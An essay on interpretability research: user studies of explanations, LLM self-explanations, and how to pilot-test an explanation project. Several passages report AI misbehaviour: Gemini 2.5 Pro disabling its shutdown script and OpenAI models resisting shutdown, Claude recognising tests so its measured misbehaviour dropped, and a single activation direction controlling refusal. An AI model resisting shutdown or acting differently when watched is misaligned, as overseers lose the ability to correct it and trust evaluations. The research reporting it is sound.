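In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests with 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the model's outputs after seeing examples without explanations, and again after seeing explanations. Half of the test cases were ones the model got wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the right answer themselves.

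Only two of the five methods clearly improved students' predictions. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by about 10 points, from 63%. Even these results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would make about one of them significant at the 5% level. But each estimate had a margin of error of roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed smaller benefits. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much they helped. A combination of several methods was among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve predictions.

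In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a much larger series of experiments, with about 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some could see how much each fact counted, and others couldn't. All the versions gave the same prices. As expected, people who could see how much each fact counted in the two-fact model were best at predicting its prices, but they didn't follow its estimates more closely than the others did.

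Seeing the model's weights also made people worse at catching its large mistakes. In one test, the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who saw only the price. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from how strange the apartment was. A person can therefore have an accurate mental model of a system and still fail to notice when the system is wrong, because noticing also requires thinking about the apartment being priced.

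### When language models explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in plain words, so readers don't have to learn unfamiliar notation. These explanations often don't match what happens inside the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition when it had used a different one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help anyway. Participants saw a yes-or-no question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" along with GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to a variant such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" They predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

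The explanations made predictions more accurate, both for people and for other language models. A weaker model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer helped no more than a justification written afterwards. Some of the models' gain may have come from guessing more often rather than understanding better. They could decline to guess, and the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was as low as 40% on some yes-or-no questions, which suggests that declining counted as a mistake. People's gain may partly reflect practice, because they saw the explanations only in the second phase.

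An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader predict a model's answers. If GPT-4's explanation gives a figure for a cheetah's top speed, a reader can predict its answer about sports cars even if the model reached its first answer in some other way. This works for questions close to the original, but the explanation is little help when the model's real process would produce a different answer from the one the explanation suggests.

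The benefit also depends on the task. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on longer outputs and found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news articles, but helped them much less in predicting its medical suggestions. They concluded that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A reader can apply a described skill to a new article, but an explanation of one medical suggestion may not include the facts needed to predict the next one.

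Fluent explanations can also create false confidence. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' answers and explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations so that the confidence they expressed matched the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

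## Judging feasibility before starting a project

In two weeks of small tests, a researcher can learn a lot about whether a six-month attempt at an explanation is likely to succeed. There is no standard procedure. Some of the steps below are documented practice, but others, including the calculation that turns test results into a decision, are inferences from the experiments and theorems already described.

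### Purpose, scope and precision

Some purposes require very little understanding. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on these tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that tracked whether it represented the situation as a test. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had to check that the subtraction wasn't causing the misbehaviour, but they didn't need to know how the model recognised tests.

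Ruling out hidden deception requires far more. A deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear, which is a reason to look inside it. But in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda argues that looking inside probably can't provide highly reliable safeguards, meaning perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he used to believe it could. The tools make errors, and a researcher who finds no deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure. One commenter suggested that 99.9% would be enough, because people could then run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover.

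A researcher can see from the model's behaviour when steering fails on some prompts, but a search for deception that misses something gives the same result as one where there was nothing to find. So a project to change a model's behaviour can be feasible even when a project to prove that the same model lacks a behaviour is not.

The next step is to write down the scope and precision of the explanation you want, because without a target, almost any result can pass for an explanation. The interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob writes in *Dmitry’s Koan*, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Suppose a company wants to know when its chatbot will admit that it doesn't recognise someone's name. A researcher might aim to predict, for English questions about athletes, whether the chatbot will answer or say it doesn't know, and to be right at least 85% of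 the time.

Vaintrob's example of too little precision is a table that predicts each word from the two or three words before it. The table accounts for most of the improvement that training brings to a large language model. To see how this can happen, suppose that a model chooses among 50,000 tokens. The usual measure of its error is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct token. Random guessing scores $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8. If the table scores 4 and the trained model scores 2 (both invented figures), the table has recovered

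$$\frac{10.8 - 4}{10.8 - 2} \approx 77\%$$

of the improvement. But a score of 4 is like choosing among 55 equally likely tokens, and a score of 2 is like choosing among 7. Nobody would mistake the table's writing for the model's.

A project can also demand too complete an explanation. Training leaves random noise in the weights, and a network can memorise individual examples. Vaintrob imagines a quotation from obscure fan fiction that appears a few dozen times online. A circuit for it would slightly improve the model's predictions, but few people would want an explanation that included it. He suggests measuring precision with weaker versions of the same model, such as copies saved earlier in training. A mechanism that already works in a much weaker copy probably belongs in even a rough explanation, while one that appears only near the end of training may be a refinement.

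### Tests that take days

Sometimes nobody needs to look inside the model. In some experiments, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they stopped there. (Some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

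If a question does require an explanation of the network, these tests can show early on whether one is likely:

| Question | Cheap test | Good result | Bad result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a short explanation that gives a shortcut? | Fit a small model or short program to the behaviour | A few rules predict most outputs on new inputs | Accuracy improves only as the rules multiply | Standard baseline; its use as a forecast is an inference |
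| Are there separable parts? | Plot the performance recovered against the number of components kept | A few components recover most of it | Performance returns only when nearly everything is back | Standard in circuit research; its use as a forecast is an inference |
| Is the explanation the same across networks? | Repeat over training seeds | The same algorithm each time | Different algorithms | Established in research; its use in a pilot is an inference |
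| Can the method single out the right explanation? | Run it on a null model and on a network with a known algorithm | It finds nothing in the null model and the right algorithm in the other | It finds equally good explanations in both | Established control |
| Can people grasp it? | Have a colleague predict outputs from a draft | Predictions clearly improve | The colleague finds the draft clear but predicts no better | Established test; the one-person version is an inference |
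| What will it cost? | Set a two-week limit | A prediction that an experiment confirms | No testable prediction | DeepMind's published practice |

The order of the tests matters because one failure can make the others unnecessary. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, recommends starting with the tasks that are likely to reveal a failure soonest. If a task takes time $t$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a failure is equally likely to show up at any point during the work, the failure rate is

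$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln p}{t}$$

A 30-minute task with a 90% chance of success has a failure rate of 0.21 per hour. A four-hour task with a 40% chance has a slightly higher rate, 0.23, so it should come first. If failures show up only at the end of a task, the better measure is $(1-p)/t$, which gives 0.20 and 0.15 and reverses the order. Steinhardt made up these numbers and admits that nobody can estimate them so precisely. He mainly wants to avoid finishing all the easy parts of a project before discovering that the hard part is impossible.

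**Fitting a short program.** For the chatbot, the researcher could ask about 500 athletes, fit a rule to half of the responses using facts such as how often each name appears online, and then test the rule on the other half. Steinhardt recommends comparing such a result with a baseline, which a trivial method achieves, and a ceiling, which no method can exceed. If the chatbot answers 70% of the questions, always predicting an answer gives a baseline of 70%. If it gives its usual response to each question 90% of the time when asked repeatedly, the ceiling is 90%. A rule that is right 86% of the time would then cover four fifths of the range between baseline and ceiling.

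A good fit shows that a short description of the outputs exists, though the network may work in some other way. A bad fit is weaker evidence, because a different kind of short description may still fit. For example, a short list of rules about which numbers are large or small would do badly on addition modulo 113, even though a one-line program gives every answer. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so it is important to find out why it failed.

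**Counting components.** To plot performance against components, the researcher ranks them by how much harm it does to disable each one, keeps the top $k$, and replaces the activations of the rest with their averages. If $m(k)$ is the score with $k$ of $n$ components kept, the share of performance recovered is

$$R(k) = \frac{m(k) - m(0)}{m(n) - m(0)}$$

A curve that reaches 90% with ten components out of 1,000 is a good sign. If reaching 90% takes 600 components, a person could follow the result only if those components formed a few groups. The researcher should draw the curve using at least two ways of disabling components, since this choice can change the result, and compare it with curves for components chosen at random. Disabling an important component can have little effect if backup components take over. A steep curve identifies the few components that matter, but they may still be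 impossible to interpret.

**Repeating over seeds.** Training small networks from five seeds may take only a day. For larger models, researchers can sometimes use existing sets, such as the 25 versions of the language model BERT that Google researchers released in 2021, which differ only in their seeds. Finding the same algorithm in all five of five networks doesn't show that nearly all seeds would lead to it. If only 55% did, five in a row would still happen about 5% of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). Disagreement between seeds is a serious problem for a general theory, but it matters much less to a company that only wants to explain the one model it uses.

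A method needs to be tested on a null model, as the random-weights result for sparse autoencoders shows, and it also needs to succeed on a network whose algorithm is already known. One way to get such a network is to build it by hand. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle network that the trading firm Jane Street published. A student who looked at its last layer saw that all the weights were whole numbers and realized at once that nobody had trained the network.

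Hand-built networks come with a known algorithm, but they are less realistic than trained networks and may be much tidier. The algorithms in trained networks are often unknown. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* provides small trained networks for practice, including one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten. Even small networks can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the largest that the center more or less fully understood had 32. This is a warning for anyone planning to explain everything a network does, though the center's standard is much stricter than most practical purposes require.

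The researcher writes a one-page draft of the explanation and asks a colleague outside the project to predict the system's outputs for 40 new inputs, before and after reading it. Some of the inputs should be ones on which the system behaves unexpectedly, as in Hase and Bansal's study. With 40 inputs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so this test can detect only large improvements. A small improvement is a reason to test more people before spending six months on the project.

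### When to stop

Google DeepMind's team sets a time limit on exploratory work before starting, ideally two weeks, and recommends asking every few days what the main finding is. At the end of the period, the researchers look for a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal and can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular intervention. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. They may extend the period once, again with a fixed limit, and discussing the decision with someone outside the project helps.

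One project that passed this test is directly relevant to the chatbot. Researchers studying false answers from language models found autoencoder features that seemed to respond to whether a model had learned facts about a person or thing. If these features control whether a model answers, changing them should change whether it answers. When the researchers changed them, the models made up answers instead of replying "I don't know", or replied "I don't know" to simple questions. Someone explaining the chatbot's behaviour could try the same experiment in the first two weeks.

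DeepMind's team prefers tests whose results don't depend on interpretability concepts. Showing that a direction in a model's activations makes the model blackmail people more often is better evidence than showing that a feature has a plausible label. A researcher can also judge a pilot too generously. In *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) warns that many research insights are false when no one has actively tried to disprove them.

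These rules come from experience, not from a comparison of projects that did and didn't use them. Steinhardt reports that he went from making little progress in over a year to finishing about one project every four months, but he had made other changes as well. Some successful researchers work differently. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the model's usual persona. DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group could work this way because it had good judgement and early access to models that few people had studied.

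One commenter objected that planning for useful results within ten years steers people away from the most important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how his theory would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some researchers should do it. The team treats the two-week limit as a time to decide deliberately whether to continue, and recommends a longer limit for work with slower experiments, such as designing new architectures.

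### A decision with invented numbers

After a pilot, the researcher has to decide what a pass or a fail means. As an invented example, suppose that 25% of similar projects have succeeded, so the project starts with a 25% chance of being feasible. Suppose also that 80% of feasible projects pass a two-week pilot, as do 30% of infeasible ones.

Out of 400 such projects, 100 are feasible. The pilot passes 80 of these and also passes 90 of the 300 infeasible ones. So 80 of the 170 projects that pass are feasible:

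$$P(\text{feasible} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.3} \approx 47\%$$

Of the 230 that fail, 20 (about 9%) are feasible. Passing nearly doubles a project's chance of success, but the project is still slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

Whether a 47% chance is good enough depends on what the project costs and what success is worth. Suppose the full project takes 24 weeks, and the researcher would give up 80 weeks of other work for a successful explanation. The project is worth starting if its chance of success is above 24/80, or 30%. At 25%, it isn't worth starting without a pilot, because the average return is $0.25 \times 80 - 24 = -4$ weeks. Running the pilot first and continuing only after a pass gives

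$$0.2 \times 80 - 0.425 \times 24 - 2 = 3.8 \text{ weeks}$$

since 20% of projects are feasible and pass, 42.5% pass altogether, and every pilot takes two weeks. The pilot makes the project worthwhile because it usually stops the researcher from spending 24 weeks on something infeasible.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate:

| Starting chance | Chance after a pass | Chance after a fail | Average return from starting at once | Average return from a pilot first |
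|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 3% | −16 weeks | −4 weeks |
| 25% | 47% | 9% | −4 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| 50% | 73% | 22% | 16 weeks | 16.8 weeks |

With a starting chance of 10%, the researcher should skip even the pilot, since passing it wouldn't justify the full project. At 50%, running the pilot first is only slightly better than going straight to the full project. With these costs, the pilot is the best option when the starting chance is between about 18% and 53%.

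A starting estimate is often too imprecise to show which of these cases applies. If it comes from one success among four earlier projects, the best guess is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 81%. All three rows of the table fit that evidence. The researcher could look for more earlier projects, and should at least distinguish tasks that follow a rule from tasks that depend on memorised facts. Anthropic reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, which is a rough guide, but that figure covers single prompts, not whole projects.

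Nobody has measured how well pilots like this predict success in interpretability. A laboratory could start by recording a forecast for each project and comparing it with the outcome. It would also have to occasionally continue a project that failed its pilot, because otherwise it would never find out how many of those projects were feasible.

The tests are also not independent, because one easy choice of inputs can help a project pass several of them at once. If they were independent and each had the same pass rates as this pilot, passing all five would raise a 25% chance to 98%. It is safer to make one judgement from all the results than to multiply the evidence from each.

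### How reliable such judgements are

Experts have often been wrong about what people could ever explain. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could learn the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars, but never their chemical composition. By 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown that elements leave characteristic lines in the spectrum of light, and Kirchhoff had used dark lines in sunlight to identify sodium in the Sun's atmosphere. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of these lines two decades before Comte's prediction, but in 1835 nobody knew what caused them. Comte was right that nobody could collect a sample from a star, but he didn't foresee that chemists could identify its elements from its light.

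In an 1872 lecture, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond said that science would never explain what matter and force ultimately are, or how physical processes produce consciousness. He argued that even complete knowledge of the atoms in a brain wouldn't show why their motion comes with experience. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right, so his prediction hasn't clearly failed.

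Optimists make mistakes too. In September 1930, the mathematician David Hilbert rejected du Bois-Reymond's pessimism in a speech in Königsberg, saying that mathematics had no unsolvable problems. The day before, at a conference in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved in the standard formal systems of mathematics.

We can't estimate from these cases how often such predictions fail, because people remember the spectacular failures best. But the cases show why a proved impossibility deserves more weight than a predicted one. Abel's proof about the quintic covers every formula in radicals, including those nobody has tried, whereas Comte's prediction depended on the methods he could imagine. When someone claims that a network can't have a usable explanation, a researcher should ask for the theorem and check whether its assumptions fit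 the project. Without a theorem, the claim is a forecast that could change when new tools arrive. Recording the reason for abandoning a project is useful because the reason may stop applying. For example, "we can't afford to label a million features" stopped being a good reason once language models could write the labels.

Predictions about neural networks are also hard to check because few people wrote them down. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, recalled in a comment on *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models* that when he entered biology twelve years earlier, he expected living systems to be hopelessly messy but found them much less so. He thinks the same happened with neural networks, where many people had doubted that researchers would find interpretable structure. He adds that the structure is often not what people guessed, which is a reason to run a pilot even when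 the first hypothesis looks wrong.

Another commenter, who had also done interpretability research and hadn't found networks so simple, suggested measuring simplicity by how much of a model's performance people could reproduce with a manual of a given length. In an invented example, a 300-kilobyte manual lets people reach an error of 2.5, compared with the language model's own 2. That manual would be about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel. A person could study it but couldn't keep all of it in mind. Wentworth may be right that networks contain a lot of simple structure, even if a complete manual would be far too long.

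David Krueger was more pessimistic. In a footnote to *Cars and Elephants*, Krueger (2022) says that people probably could not fully understand very capable AI systems, even with the right instructions and tools, since intelligence may depend on concepts, such as fairness, that have no simple core. He separates this from the question of whether engineers could build such systems to be interpretable without making them much less competitive. His main argument is that if engineers can build interpretable systems, they should do that instead of trying to extract explanations from existing networks. He compares this to wanting a safe vehicle and choosing to repair a broken car rather than tinker with a working elephant.

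Commenters on Krueger's essay disagreed about how much progress people had expected. LawrenceC thought that three years earlier, many people would have said that nobody would ever find a complicated circuit in GPT-2 small. habryka hadn't noticed much surprise, found progress slower than he had hoped, and asked for examples of people who had predicted even less. This disagreement would be easier to settle if researchers had written down dated forecasts.

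Nanda's own view has changed considerably. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. Nanda knows the difficulties better than most people, so his judgement is useful for planning a project this year. But it is weak evidence that an explanation will never be possible, because he calls forecasts of research progress highly questionable and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

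### If the full explanation isn't feasible

A project that fails its pilot may still be feasible with a narrower scope. For example, researchers studied only why models refuse harmful requests, not everything models do with them. They found that in many models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. They predicted that the models would stop refusing without that direction, and confirmed this. For the chatbot, a researcher could leave out athletes who share a name with someone famous.

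The narrower explanation still has to serve its purpose, and people disagree about how narrow it can be. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Krueger, argued that researchers can get some evidence about whether a model is lying without understanding how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger thought they would probably need to understand that too. Greenblatt's claim seems more plausible if researchers need a warning sign that can sometimes be wrong than if they need a guarantee.

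A coarser explanation may also be enough. Google DeepMind's team suspects that some clear structure underlies the main patterns in a network's behaviour, but that many messy rules of thumb also affect performance. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin focused on the main patterns when they compared a language model before and after training to reason step by step. Much of the difference came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the trained model went back to check its work. The original model could also do this if someone supplied the word "Wait", but it was bad at judging when to go back.

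One explanation of a model's further training is that it largely teaches the model when to use abilities it already has. In a test of this explanation, the original model wrote while the trained model only signalled when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The explanation therefore gives a useful mental model in a single sentence, without describing any circuit. A still coarser option is to explain how a network learned instead of how it works now, as Lillicrap and Kording recommend.

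The model could also help its user find the right level of detail. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) proposes conversations in which a language model works out what its user understands and uses this to help them build a better mental model of the language model. The user should still test that mental model by making predictions, because language models can give convincing but false accounts of themselves. The approach is also poorly suited to detecting deception because it depends on the model's cooperation.

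The last option is to start with a system simple enough for people to understand. This often works for decisions based on a small table of facts. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin pointed out that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program used by American courts. A person can memorise these rules and apply them in seconds, but they aren't necessarily fair.

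For language models, this option is much harder. Wentworth replied to Krueger that engineers don't know the principles they would need to design such a system, and that studying existing models is a way to learn them. Koen Holtman agreed with Krueger, noting that software engineers who need provable safety design for it from the beginning rather than try to prove that a tangled existing program is safe. Weight-sparse networks show that engineers can design a language model to be somewhat easier to understand, but DeepMind's team saw no sign in 2025 that such methods would become efficient enough for the most capable models. A company that needs one of those models will probably have to accept a narrower or coarser explanation.
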